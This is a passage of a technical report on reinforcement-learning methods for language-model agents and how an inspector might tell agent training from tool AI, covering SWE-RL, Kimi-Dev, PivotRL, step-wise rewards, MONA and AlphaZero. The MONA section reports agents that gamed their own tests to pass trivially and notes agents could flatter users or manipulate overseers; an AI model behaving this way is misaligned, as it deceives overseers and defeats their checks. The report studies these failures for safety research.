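The `similarity` function, from Python's standard library, returns twice the length of the matching text divided by the combined length of the two patches. If each patch has 100 characters and 80 of them match, the score is 160/200, or 0.8. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, but the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, because programmers can write the same repair in many ways.

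The same variety weakens the similarity score, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. In the billing example, a correct patch that distributes the leftover cents with different code could score badly, while a copy of the real patch with one plus sign changed to a minus would score nearly 1. To an inspector, this grader would look even less like agent training than DeepSeek's, because it has no tests or sandbox and a developer could use the same few lines of code to grade a translation.

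Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, for 1,600 steps with GRPO. They first tested only its ability to repair bugs, giving it the right files and taking one patch per bug. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 5.4 to 34.8. Much of the gain came from better formatting, since the original model wrote its edits in the required form only 12.2% of the time. The original model scored 16.6 with a majority vote over 20 attempts, which filtered out badly formatted ones.

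In a complete test, the trained model resolved 41.0% of the tasks. It worked inside Agentless Mini, a simplified version of the fixed workflow that DeepSeek used with R1, and wrote 500 candidate patches for each bug. The workflow also prompts the model to find the relevant files and write tests that reproduce the bug, and the model could do both without having been trained on either. The model also improved on tasks outside software repair. On CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about what a piece of code does, one score rose from 60.5 to 71.6. On a set of mathematics problems, the score rose from 63.2 to 73.7, although most of that gain disappears when answer format is judged more leniently.

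Practice at one step of a long task can therefore improve the neighbouring steps. As with R1, though, the workflow fixed the order of the steps. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, because a model in a fixed workflow can't learn from the results of its own actions, and they planned to move to agent training next.

### Kimi-Dev: a repairer and a test writer become an agent

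The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested whether single-step training helps a model become an agent. Yang and colleagues argue that developers should treat this training as preparation for an agent, not as an alternative to one. They call the skills a model learns from it "skill priors".

Kimi-Dev has 72 billion parameters and learned two roles. The repairer fixes the bug, and the test writer produces a test that exposes it. Each role consists of finding the right file and then editing it. By the time reinforcement learning began, the model was already good at finding files, so the team trained only the editing. A repair earned 1 if it passed the repository's tests and 0 otherwise, as in DeepSWE's training. The grader for the test writer is, in outline:

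```
def grade_test(repo, real_fix, new_test):
    fails_before = not passes(repo, new_test)
    passes_after = passes(apply(repo, real_fix), new_test)
    return 1 if fails_before and passes_after else 0
```

For the billing library, a test that the three shares of 100 cents add up to 100 fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it gets a reward of 1. A test that the shares of 90 cents add up to 90 passes on both, so it gets 0. Unlike DeepSWE, Kimi-Dev wrote each patch or test in a single response to a prompt that already contained the files.

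In a fixed workflow, the model resolved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test per bug. It resolved 60.4% with 40 of each and a procedure that ran the tests against the patches to choose the best patch. R1 had scored 49.2% in a similar workflow.

Yang and colleagues then converted Kimi-Dev into an agent by training it to imitate 5,016 recorded episodes in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had repaired software over many turns. The converted model chose its own actions for up to 100 turns and resolved 48.6% of the tasks on a single attempt, without any multi-turn reinforcement learning. DeepSWE, with less than half as many parameters, had reached 42.2% through end-to-end training on repository tests. SWE-agent-LM, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers used the same recorded episodes, scored 40.2%.

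#### How much the single steps contributed

To find out which part of the preparation mattered, the team converted four versions of the model into agents, from the original Qwen2.5 base model to the one that had finished reinforcement learning. After training on 100 recorded episodes, the finished version matched the best score that the base model reached with all 5,016.

It also made better use of long episodes. As the team raised the turn limit, the converted base model stopped improving much at around 50 turns, while the finished version was still improving beyond 70. Yang and colleagues suggest that the habit of checking and revising its reasoning within one long answer had carried over to its work across turns.

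To separate first repairs from later corrections, the team also used another language model to find the point in each episode when the agent had finished a repair but had not yet rerun any tests. Over three runs of the benchmark, the agent built from the base model had 484 correct repairs at that point, and the agent built from the finished version had 605. By the end of their episodes, they had gained another 94 and 113 successes, respectively. Both repair skill and the ability to recover from a bad repair had therefore improved, but most of the difference came from repair skill, which single-step training had targeted directly.

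Two other results make the contribution of reinforcement learning less certain. A version trained only on a large body of software data, without reinforcement learning, performed about as well as the finished one once both had been trained on 200 episodes. That data included synthetic examples of reasoning and of agents' interactions, which the team repeated four times, so they made up roughly half of the 150 billion tokens. Kimi-Dev was therefore not entirely new to agent work when the conversion began. Before any conversion, the finished version was also a worse agent than the version from just before reinforcement learning, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the format of the fixed workflow.

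Single-step training made Kimi-Dev a model that a developer could turn into an agent with little further training, but did not make it an agent by itself. That further training was supervised and had no grader, so an inspector who examined only the reward code would have missed the stage that mattered most. The 5,016 recorded episodes would have been much better evidence of agent training.

More recent work also found that skills carry over to tasks with tools. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on questions about business documents. The model had no access to other software's APIs during this training, but its score on AutomationBench rose by 8.0 points, compared with the paper's headline gain of 12.7 points. Training without APIs can still involve several turns, so this result only loosely supports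 Kimi-Dev's result.

### PivotRL: practising single turns from recorded episodes

Kimi-Dev's single-step prompts contained bug reports and files. *PivotRL* (2026), from NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, instead uses prompts from the middle of an agent's work. The paper presents this method as a compromise between two ways of training agents. Imitating recorded episodes takes little compute but can badly damage a model's other abilities. End-to-end reinforcement learning largely avoids that damage, but every update requires new multi-turn episodes.

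The algorithm has five steps.

1. **Record expert episodes.** A stronger model completes tasks, and the developer saves everything it wrote and every result it received.
2. **Split them into turns.** Each turn t gives one example, which consists of a state sₜ and the expert's action aₜ*. The state is the whole history of the episode up to that turn. The action is the complete output that the expert wrote next, usually a tool call.
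3. **Try each turn several times.** A frozen copy of the starting model writes K actions from each state, and the grader scores them.
4. **Keep the useful turns.** The developer keeps a turn if some of the sampled actions succeeded, some failed, and the success rate was below a chosen cutoff. These turns are the "pivots".
5. **Train on one action at a time.** From each pivot, the current model writes a group of actions. The grader scores each one, and GRPO compares the scores. The model never continues to the next turn.

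The reward for an action a in state s is

r(s, a) = 1 if a ∈ M(s), and 0 otherwise

where M(s) is the set of acceptable actions in that state. The expert's action is the reference, but the model can earn the reward with a different action that does the same job. For the selection in steps 3 and 4, the mean and variance of the K rewards are

μ(s) = (1/K) Σ r(s, aₖ) and σ²(s) = (1/K) Σ (r(s, aₖ) − μ(s))²

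and a turn qualifies if σ²(s) > 0 and μ(s) < λ, where λ is the cutoff. Because each reward is 0 or 1, the variance equals μ(1 − μ), which is zero only when every sample succeeds or every sample fails.

#### A turn from the billing episode

Suppose the eight-turn repair of `split_bill` is a recording of an expert's work. In turn 5, the expert ran the project's tests with `pytest tests/`. The prompt for this turn contains the bug report, the file listing, the file's contents, the output of 33, 33 and 33 that reproduced the bug, and the expert's first edit. The model has to write the next action.

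During selection, the frozen model writes eight actions, and three of them run a shell command as the expert did. The mean is 0.375 and the variance is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.23. With an illustrative λ of 0.6, the developer keeps the turn. If all eight samples in turn 1 made the same kind of tool call as the expert, the variance would be zero and the developer would discard that turn.

During training, a group of four actions might look like this:

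| Sampled action | Exact match with the expert | PivotRL reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run `pytest -q` in the shell | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Run `python -m pytest` in the shell | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Submit the patch | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Open the README in the file viewer | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A grader that required the expert's exact command would give all four actions 0, and the model would learn nothing. With the looser grader, the update makes the model more likely to run something in the shell at this point and less likely to submit early, which would leave the 90-cent case broken.

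The example follows PivotRL's grader for coding, which compares only tool names, so a shell command that printed the date would also have earned a reward of 1. The NVIDIA team calls this signal deliberately coarse. It rewards the right kind of operation, such as searching, editing or running code, and ignores the details. The stricter grader for command-line tasks checks the command's format, measures its similarity to the expert's command, and uses a language model to judge whether the two are interchangeable.

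The coding grader doesn't run the repository's tests, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the bug is fixed. A developer can run the whole exercise without executing any commands.

#### Why the selection and the looser reward matter

The team first tried a simpler method that sampled turns at random and required an exact match. On tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service conversations in which the agent uses tools, this method scored 57.34, slightly below the 58.44 the same model reached by imitating the same recordings. Across tau2-Bench and SWE-bench, 71% of randomly chosen turns gave no signal because the sampled actions all succeeded or all failed. Accepting equivalent actions raised the tau2-Bench score to 59.68, and selecting the pivots raised it to 63.81.

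The paper gives a mathematical reason for each change. It proves that, for an idealised version of the update, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward, √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the success rate. The standard deviation is 0.48 at a success rate of 0.375 and 0.22 at 0.95, so turns with mixed results are the best to practise.

The other result concerns what the training leaves unchanged. Let ρ be the probability that the original model chooses an acceptable action, and let β be the weight of a penalty for moving away from that model. In the idealised case, training raises ρ to

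q = ρe^(1/β) / (1 − ρ + ρe^(1/β)).

If ρ is 0.375 and β is 1, then q is 0.62. The relative odds among acceptable actions stay the same, as do those among all the others. If the model preferred `pytest -q` to `python -m pytest` before training, it still does to the same degree. Imitation instead pushes the model towards the one string the expert happened to write. The team offers this difference as a reason why PivotRL does less damage to unrelated abilities.

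#### Results

The team trained a separate copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for each kind of task and used the same recordings for PivotRL and for supervised imitation.

| Benchmark | Before training | Supervised imitation | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-Bench (customer service) | 44.35 | 58.44 | 63.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 19.07 | 37.40 | 32.67 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 5.42 | 13.75 | 20.00 |
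| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 2.50 | 1.50 | 11.30 |

PivotRL did better than imitation on three of the four benchmarks, but it was 4.73 points worse on software repair. The coarse grader may be part of the reason, since imitation also teaches a model the contents of each edit, not just the choice of tool. The model still improved by 13.60 points, which is substantial because it learned only from scores on isolated turns but had to complete whole repairs by itself in the evaluation.

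PivotRL's advantage over imitation is clearer in the effects on other abilities. On eight benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, science and translation, imitation lowered the average score by 9.83 points, while PivotRL raised it by 0.21. The worst result came from imitating recorded command-line episodes, which cut the model's score on the 2025 AIME contest from 86.04 to 21.56. Training with PivotRL on the same recordings left the score at 82.92.

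The team also compared PivotRL with end-to-end reinforcement learning on software repair, where each training episode had 12 to 25 turns. To reach PivotRL's best score of 32.67%, the end-to-end run generated about 542,000 turns and PivotRL about 133,000, roughly a quarter as many. PivotRL also took less than a fifth of the time on the same number of machines. The comparison doesn't show how high end-to-end training could eventually score.

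The count of turns also excludes the sampling done to select them. The variance test needs at least two samples per turn, and 87,718 coding turns passed it, so preparing the full set took at least 175,000 samples. A developer can reuse the selected turns, but the saving on the first run is less than fourfold.

### Nemotron 3 Super

NVIDIA used PivotRL on a much larger scale for Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company applied it to all of the model's agent domains, which were programming, search, command-line work and conversations with tools. These domains were part of a larger mix of training environments that also covered mathematics, chat and safety.

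During the stage that included PivotRL, the model's score rose from 48.00 to 64.00 on tau2-Bench and from 12.87 to 61.33 on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench gain was more than three times the one in the controlled experiment, so other parts of the mixture probably contributed. One candidate is a set of exercises in which the model wrote a patch in a single step, much as SWE-RL's model did. NVIDIA included them to prepare the model for the next stage, end-to-end training on repository tests.

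The finished model scored 60.47% on the same benchmark with the OpenHands harness. If the two evaluations are comparable, the model had most of its skill at software repair before the end-to-end stage began. An inspector looking only for long episodes would have found them in NVIDIA's pipeline, but might have credited them with abilities that came mostly from earlier training on shorter tasks.

### Recorded episodes in the prompts

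PivotRL's training data is easy to distinguish from ordinary questions because each prompt is the beginning of an agent's episode, including earlier tool calls and their results. R1's prompt for a mathematics problem, by comparison, contains only the problem and some instructions.

Selecting pivots discards many turns but doesn't remove this evidence. Every state includes the full history, so the prompt for turn 7 contains turns 1 to 6, whether or not the developer kept those turns as exercises. An inspector could reconstruct most of an episode from its last surviving prompt and count its turns much as in a log from end-to-end training. ROME's developers also started some training episodes partway through a recording, but their agent continued to the end of the task, so the harness contained a loop as well.

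The stored reference answers can also indicate agent training. R1's are numbers, expressions or expected program outputs, while PivotRL's are actions, such as a shell command or a search query. NVIDIA's public list of training environments includes one that compares the arguments of tool calls, described as "Pivot RL for tool use across conversational, SWE, and search domains". Its name begins with `single_step`, which is accurate but could mislead an inspector sorting environments by horizon.

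An agent's history in a prompt does not by itself prove agent training. A developer might train a monitor to read records of agents' work and report misconduct. Its prompts would contain the same kind of history, but the monitor would output a verdict, to be checked against a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". In PivotRL, the model outputs the next action in the episode. The inspector therefore has to read the prompt and the reference answer together. Ordinary chat training can also include earlier turns of a conversation, so the relevant evidence is a series of actions and results, not the length of the history.

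This check would have missed SWE-RL and the reinforcement learning stage of Kimi-Dev, because their prompts contain bug reports and source files, which a person could have pasted into a chat window.

### The three signs when the model writes one output

The table applies the signs literally, with each scored output as an episode.

| Training stage | Turns before the score | Credit within an attempt | Intermediate checks | Resulting system |
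|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RL | 1 | Equal | None | Component of a fixed workflow |
| Kimi-Dev, reinforcement learning | 1 | Equal | None | Component of a fixed workflow |
| Kimi-Dev, conversion | No grader | No reward | No grader | Agent |
| PivotRL | 1 | Equal | None | Agent |

All three signs indicate tool AI wherever there is a grader. That seems right for SWE-RL and for Kimi-Dev before its conversion, as it was for R1. It is wrong for PivotRL, the first case where episode horizon clearly gives the wrong result. An inspector could correct this by counting the results already in the prompt as well as those that arrive during the attempt.

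The literal reading is still defensible, however. Cohen's argument about incentives concerns what a model can gain by influencing later events. In PivotRL, the score for turn 5 depends only on the action in turn 5, so training gives the model no incentive to influence turn 6. The model's ability to complete a long task comes from the expert, whose actions made sense as parts of a longer plan. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, but the expert for PivotRL's coding tasks was another AI model, MiniMax-M2.5. If MiniMax-M2.5 had learned to plan from whole-episode rewards, the evidence would be in a different company's training code.

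Whether credit assignment and intermediate checks point to an agent depends on what the inspector counts as the episode. If it is one scored output, GRPO gives every token the same credit, and the only check comes at the end. If it is the whole recorded episode, each selected turn has its own reward, so the training divides credit among turns and checks the work before it is finished. Both signs would then correctly indicate an agent. On that reading, PivotRL's coding run has only intermediate checks, since no grader scores the completed repair.

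## Rewards for intermediate steps in mathematics, search and MONA

PivotRL scores single turns from a recorded episode, so an inspector could argue either way about whether it uses intermediate checks. Other training runs are clearer cases because their graders score several parts of the same attempt. Some of these runs train agents, and others train tool AI. One line of safety research uses step-by-step rewards to make agents less dangerous.

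### Checks and credit

An intermediate check belongs to the grader, while credit assignment belongs to the training algorithm, so a developer can have either without the other.

| | Same credit for every turn | Different credit for different turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Check at the end only** | DeepSWE | ROME, with its chunk-level credit |
| **Checks along the way** | Scores added into one total | Scores kept with the turns that earned them |

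A check is intermediate if it scores only part of an attempt, even if the program runs it after the attempt has finished. DeepSeek's format reward isn't intermediate because it applies to the complete response.

The two ideas are easy to confuse. One version of a paper on search agents is titled *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), while the title of another version ends in *Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Its experiments are useful here because they vary the checks and the credit separately.

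### Rewarding a useful search

In the first experiment, the agent could search Wikipedia once and then had to answer, so an episode had at most two turns. The grader gave these rewards:

| Turn | Check | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The search ran without an error | 0.2 |
| Search | An accepted answer appears in the search results | 0.5 |
| Answer | The final answer contains an accepted answer | 0.5 |
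| Answer | The final answer matches an accepted answer exactly | 1.0 |
| Whole episode | Correct format and tags | Up to 0.4 |

One question asks for a Canadian jazz pianist who won eight Grammy Awards. Ignoring format, an agent that found the article on Oscar Peterson but gave the wrong name would receive 0.7 for its search and nothing for its answer. An agent that skipped the search and answered correctly from memory would receive nothing for the first turn and 1.5 for the second.

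Zeng and colleagues trained three versions of the model with GRPO. The version rewarded only for the outcome ended up making no successful searches. The second version, with all the rewards added into one total and spread over both turns, gave exactly the right answer 33.5% of the time. In the third, the algorithm used the search rewards to calculate separate credit for the first turn. That version gave exactly the right answer 50.1% of the time, and all its searches ran correctly.

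The best evidence in favour of the sign comes from a run that was meant to train a search agent but produced a model that answered from memory. Adding intermediate checks with separate credit made it search. But Search-R1 learned to search from a final check alone, so intermediate checks aren't always necessary.

#### A judge for every turn

The second experiment used Search-R1's set-up. GPT-OSS-120B, a large language model given the correct answer, scored each search turn. It added 0.1 for the right format or subtracted 0.2 for the wrong one, added 0.3 if the passages helped, and subtracted 0.1 for every search so far.

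Under these rules, the search in the perfume episode that identified Britney Spears would probably have scored 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the one that found her birthplace 0.2. The unnecessary third search would probably have scored 0.1 if the judge rated the passages about McComb as helpful and −0.2 if it didn't. The penalty therefore discourages an agent from checking a conclusion it has already reached.

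All three versions in the comparison used PPO. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 43.2% with a final check alone, 42.9% with intermediate scores merged into the total, and 44.7% with the judge's scores kept with their turns. The paper describes the improvement over the final check as about 3.5%, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is only 1.5 percentage points. The merged result comes from an earlier paper with its own reward design, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Correct formatting improved more, from 89.5% to 99.9%. Two other methods with turn-level rewards, StepSearch and PPR, scored 37.3% and 39.3%, both lower than the final check alone.

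#### Sokoban

The effects were larger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Zeng and colleagues gave a small model 10 points for solving a puzzle, 1 for each box on a target and 0.5 for correct format, and subtracted 0.1 for each step that left the puzzle unsolved. The table shows the share of puzzles solved after training.

| Rewards | GRPO | PPO |
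|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Intermediate scores merged into the total | 25.8% | 50.8% |
| Intermediate scores kept with their turns | – | 65.6% |

With PPO, adding the checks improved results by 12.5 points, and assigning each score to its own turn improved them by another 14.8. The last two rows use the same grader tests, so an inspector who read only the grader could not tell which of the two runs was under way.

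Each puzzle had only one box, so placing it on the target solved the puzzle. The point for a placed box therefore did not measure partial progress, and the format reward and the penalty for unfinished steps probably had more effect. A developer might well include such rewards without seeing them as a way to supervise an agent's plan.

### Progressive point matching

A written solution to a mathematics problem also has parts that a grader can score, even though the model writes it in one go. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, start with one reference solution per problem. A language model breaks it into reasoning points, which are intermediate results such as a lemma or a calculated quantity. The last point is the final answer. The grader then counts the reference points that a response has reached:

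φ(s) = Σᵢ 1(pᵢ ∈ s)

Here s is the set of points reached so far, p₁ to pₙ are the reference points, and 1(pᵢ ∈ s) is 1 if the response has reached point pᵢ and 0 otherwise. The reward for segment k of the response is the number of points it adds:

rₖ = φₖ − φₖ₋₁, with φ₀ = 0.

For solutions written in a single response, Fu and colleagues divide the permitted length into four equal chunks. A judge model receives each chunk along with everything before it and decides which points the response has reached.

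One of their problems asks for the number of adult animals in Beverly Forest and buries the relevant facts among others about owls, koalas and kangaroos. The reference solution has four points:

1. Pine Ridge has 4 adult eagles.
2. Beverly Forest has 4 more than that, so it has 8.
3. There are no other adult animals in Beverly Forest, so the total is 8.
4. The final answer is 8.

Three possible responses would earn these rewards:

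| Response | Points reached after each chunk | Reward for each chunk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference solution | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Finds the first 4 eagles, then goes wrong | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Starts badly, then gets 8 by another route | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 4 |

The last response gets full marks because of a rule called shortcutting. When a response reaches a point, it also gets credit for any earlier points that the new one makes redundant, and the final answer makes all of them redundant. Without this rule, a response that collected many points and then failed could outscore one that succeeded by a different route. The paper proves that, with the rule, the best possible behaviour is the same as under a check of the final answer, provided a model could learn to solve the problem reliably.

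#### Why the extra checks help

With only a final check, successes become rare as problems get longer. Suppose a solution has n steps and the model completes each with probability p once it has completed the ones before it. The paper shows that the ratio of learning signal to noise shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). If p is 0.5, this factor is 1/16 for 8 steps and 1/4,096 for 24. With separate credit for each step, the ratio stays roughly constant when every step depends on the one before and grows when the steps are independent.

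The experiments with a small Qwen3 model broadly agree. The table gives success rates, in percent, on synthetic word problems of three lengths.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logical correctness of each chunk | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points reached, equal credit throughout | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
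| Points reached, separate credit for chunks | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On the shortest problems, separate credit did slightly worse than a plain check of the answer. On the longest, only combining intermediate checks with separate credit helped much. Rewarding logical correctness did badly throughout, perhaps because a chain of correct statements may still fail to reach the answer. This fits DeepSeek's decision to give up on scoring reasoning steps.

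The point rewards supplement the final check. Fu and colleagues add the ordinary reward for a correct answer to the reward for every chunk. Without the correct-answer reward, success on the longest problems fell from 19.1% to 6.3%.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 382 problems that it could almost never solve. GRPO with a final check left its success rate at 0.4%, while point rewards raised it to 3.5%. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 2.3% to 14.8%. The advantage was less consistent on more ordinary problems. After training on a broader set, the model with point rewards scored 53.5% on the 2025 AIME contest, compared with 56.0% for the one with a final check.

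In all these mathematics runs, the model writes one response and receives no outside input while writing it. The runs train tool AI, but the sign would flag them as agent training. Fu and colleagues use the same reward in multi-turn exercises, where each segment is a turn, so an inspector could find the same reward formula in single-turn and multi-turn training. One of these exercises is a series of unrelated arithmetic puzzles. The harness supplies the next puzzle whatever the model answered, so even over multiple turns the model gets no results of its own actions to respond to.

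### Credit from hindsight

The sign also misses agents whose training assigns credit to each step without scoring intermediate steps. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with a single reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. Their algorithm, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), estimates the value of each action by comparing it with actions from successful episodes.

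1. The agent makes several attempts at each task, and the grader scores the final answers.
2. A small language model converts each action and its context into a list of numbers. Actions with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "Britney Spears birthplace" and "Where was Britney Spears born?" end up close together.
3. The algorithm compares the distribution of all the actions with the distribution of actions from successful episodes. It calculates the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the lowest cost of reshaping one into the other.
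4. The same calculation gives every action a score, which is higher for actions that are more typical of success.
5. The algorithm combines this score with the usual GRPO advantage.

The formula for the last step is

A = (A_E + ωA_S) / (1 + ω)

where A_E is the advantage of the whole episode, A_S is the normalised score of the action, and ω sets the weight of that score.

Suppose one of four attempts at the perfume question succeeds. GRPO gives each failed attempt an advantage of −0.58. One of these began with a sensible query about the fragrance but later looked up the wrong singer. If the sensible query has an A_S of +1, the mistaken one has −1, and ω is 1, their advantages are +0.21 and −0.79. The update therefore reinforces a good action that GRPO would have discouraged because the episode failed.

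On seven sets of search questions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.5% with GRPO, 40.5% with PPO and 44.1% with HPO. On TextCraft, the crafting game, the same model scored 87% with GRPO, 89% with PPO and 93% with HPO. The extra calculation took about two seconds per training step, or 0.8% of the total.

The grader in these runs is as simple as Search-R1's, and all the finer distinctions come from the training algorithm.

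In another test, Jiang and colleagues left the final reward out of the update. They scored actions by comparing them with stored successful episodes from the starting model, and calculated outcome rewards only to monitor progress. The resulting 3-billion-parameter agent was only marginally worse. An inspector would have found a working answer checker in that code and might have mistaken it for the source of the training signal. The scores are also close to intermediate checks, since comparing an action with stored successful ones is much like PivotRL's comparison with an expert's action.

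### MONA: step-wise reward as a safety measure

The developers of these search and mathematics systems wanted faster or more stable learning, whereas Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to limit what an agent learns. They were concerned about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Developers usually change the reward when they notice the bad behaviour, but this fails if the behaviour is a multi-step plan that no person can follow.

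Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce such plans because an action gets credit for what comes after it. At step i, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. MONA, which stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", replaces this with

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for action aᵢ in state sᵢ and rᴬ is an overseer's approval. The overseer, who may be a person or a model, estimates how useful the action will be later. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long task, but its foresight has to come from the overseer's judgement instead of from trying plans and seeing which ones pay.

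#### An agent that writes its own tests

In one experiment, an agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in ordinary language. It first wrote test cases and earned a reward if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based on how the program did on those tests.

Suppose the task is to write a function that determines whether a number is prime. The agent could write correct tests for 7, 11 and 13, but a program that always answers "yes" would pass them because all three numbers are prime. Suppose also that the easy tests and a thorough set each earn an immediate reward of 1, but the agent can expect another 1 for its program after the easy tests and only 0.6 after the thorough ones. With γ = 1, ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total reward is 2.0, compared with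 1.6 for the thorough set. MONA uses only the immediate reward, which is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favour the easy tests, and an overseer's approval could give the thorough set the higher reward.

Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment with ten random seeds for each method. The agents with ordinary training learned to write tests that made the programming trivial. They earned high measured reward but did poorly on separate, high-quality tests that they had not written. The MONA agents earned lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests.

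In this experiment, ordinary training produced an agent that cheated and MONA produced one that didn't, though both methods rewarded individual steps. Only ordinary training let the reward for the program influence the credit for the tests.

The paper also formalizes the argument. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Cohen's reasoning about boxed myopic AI is similar, but his agent's incentives extend to the end of the episode rather than just the current step.

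#### What it costs and what it leaves unsolved

An overseer will not approve of a good plan that it cannot understand, so a MONA agent may fail to learn it. The paper's example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which was brilliant but looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks from those systems limited. They proposed it for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

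One of the search experiments gives a rough idea of how much MONA could reduce accuracy. Zeng and colleagues also trained an agent on separate turns, crediting each turn only with its own score from the judge. Accuracy fell from 44.7% to 29.3%, and agents trained on separate turns often scored well on individual turns while failing the task. This is not a fair test of MONA, because the judge's scores didn't estimate future usefulness. Splitting up the episodes must also have caused part of the drop, since training on separate turns with the outcome reward reached only 33.5%.

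MONA also doesn't prevent some kinds of reward hacking. An agent can still win approval with a single misleading action, such as telling users what they want to hear, and it has an incentive to manipulate the overseer. A model might also have learned a bad long-term strategy at another stage of training. MONA removes the reward for such a strategy, but the model might still follow it.

### What an inspector can infer

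Intermediate checks show that the developer could recognise partial success and thought it worth rewarding. Their presence alone doesn't show what kind of system the run will produce, but what they test can help show this. Only a system with a search tool can earn 0.2 for a search that ran without an error, so that line of code is good evidence of agent training. A model can reach a reasoning step by writing text, so a check for one is compatible with training either an agent or a model that only writes text.

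The absence of intermediate checks is even weaker evidence of what kind of system is being trained, since R1, DeepSWE and the HPO search agents all lack them. But if the horizon or harness already shows that a run is training an agent, the lack of intermediate checks is a reason for more concern. Nobody judged the agent's steps during that stage of training, so the agent could learn any plan that led to a passing result.

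An inspector who finds intermediate checks in agent training must still determine whether they make the agent more cautious. MONA requires that reward from later steps not count towards earlier ones, and that the overseer's approval not depend on what happened after the action. The search agent that Zeng and colleagues trained with a judge meets neither condition, because its training used γ = 1 and the judge took the search results into account. An inspector can easily read γ in a configuration file, but finding out what information a judge receives takes more work.

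A rule that treated intermediate checks as evidence of agent training could therefore do harm, because developers might remove the checks and reward only the final result to avoid it. They could probably still train agents, as DeepSWE's developers did, but the agents would be freer to learn plans that no overseer had approved.

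## AlphaZero and AlphaProof: narrow systems trained over long episodes

AlphaGo was rewarded for winning games, but Aguirre would still let developers build it because it is narrow. Google DeepMind's later systems AlphaZero, which plays board games, and AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, are hard cases for an inspector looking for signs of agent training. Both learned to pursue a goal through many actions, so they are agents in the technical sense, but a rule aimed at general autonomous systems would presumably allow them.

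### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It was given the rules and started with random moves. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the final result. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, concentrating on moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, and the program draws its move from those.

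The only reward comes at the end of the game. The result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

for positions from the game. The first term moves the estimate towards the actual result, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. Capturing a queen earns nothing by itself.

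If a program blundered on move 20 but won on move 60, GRPO would reinforce the blunder along with its other moves. In AlphaZero, if the search at move 20 favoured a better move, the update makes that move more likely, even though the program didn't play it. The final result affects which move is reinforced only indirectly, through the value estimates that guide the search.

The chess version of AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none. One of its wins took 117 moves. At the training speed of 40 milliseconds per move, a game that long would last about nine seconds, so AlphaZero's horizon spans many turns but only seconds of time.

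### AlphaProof

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. People usually build a Lean proof from tactics, small programs that change what remains to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) treats building a proof as a one-player game.

| Element | Definition in AlphaProof |
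|---|---|
| State | The current hypotheses and remaining goals, which the model receives as text |
| Action | One tactic, written as text |
| Check | Lean runs the tactic and, if it is valid, updates the hypotheses and goals |
| Episode | From a new statement to a complete verified proof, or until the computing budget runs out |
| Reward | −1 for each tactic |
| Return | The sum of the rewards to the end; if the proof splits into subgoals, the lowest return among them |

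A short example is the theorem that "P and Q" implies "Q and P".

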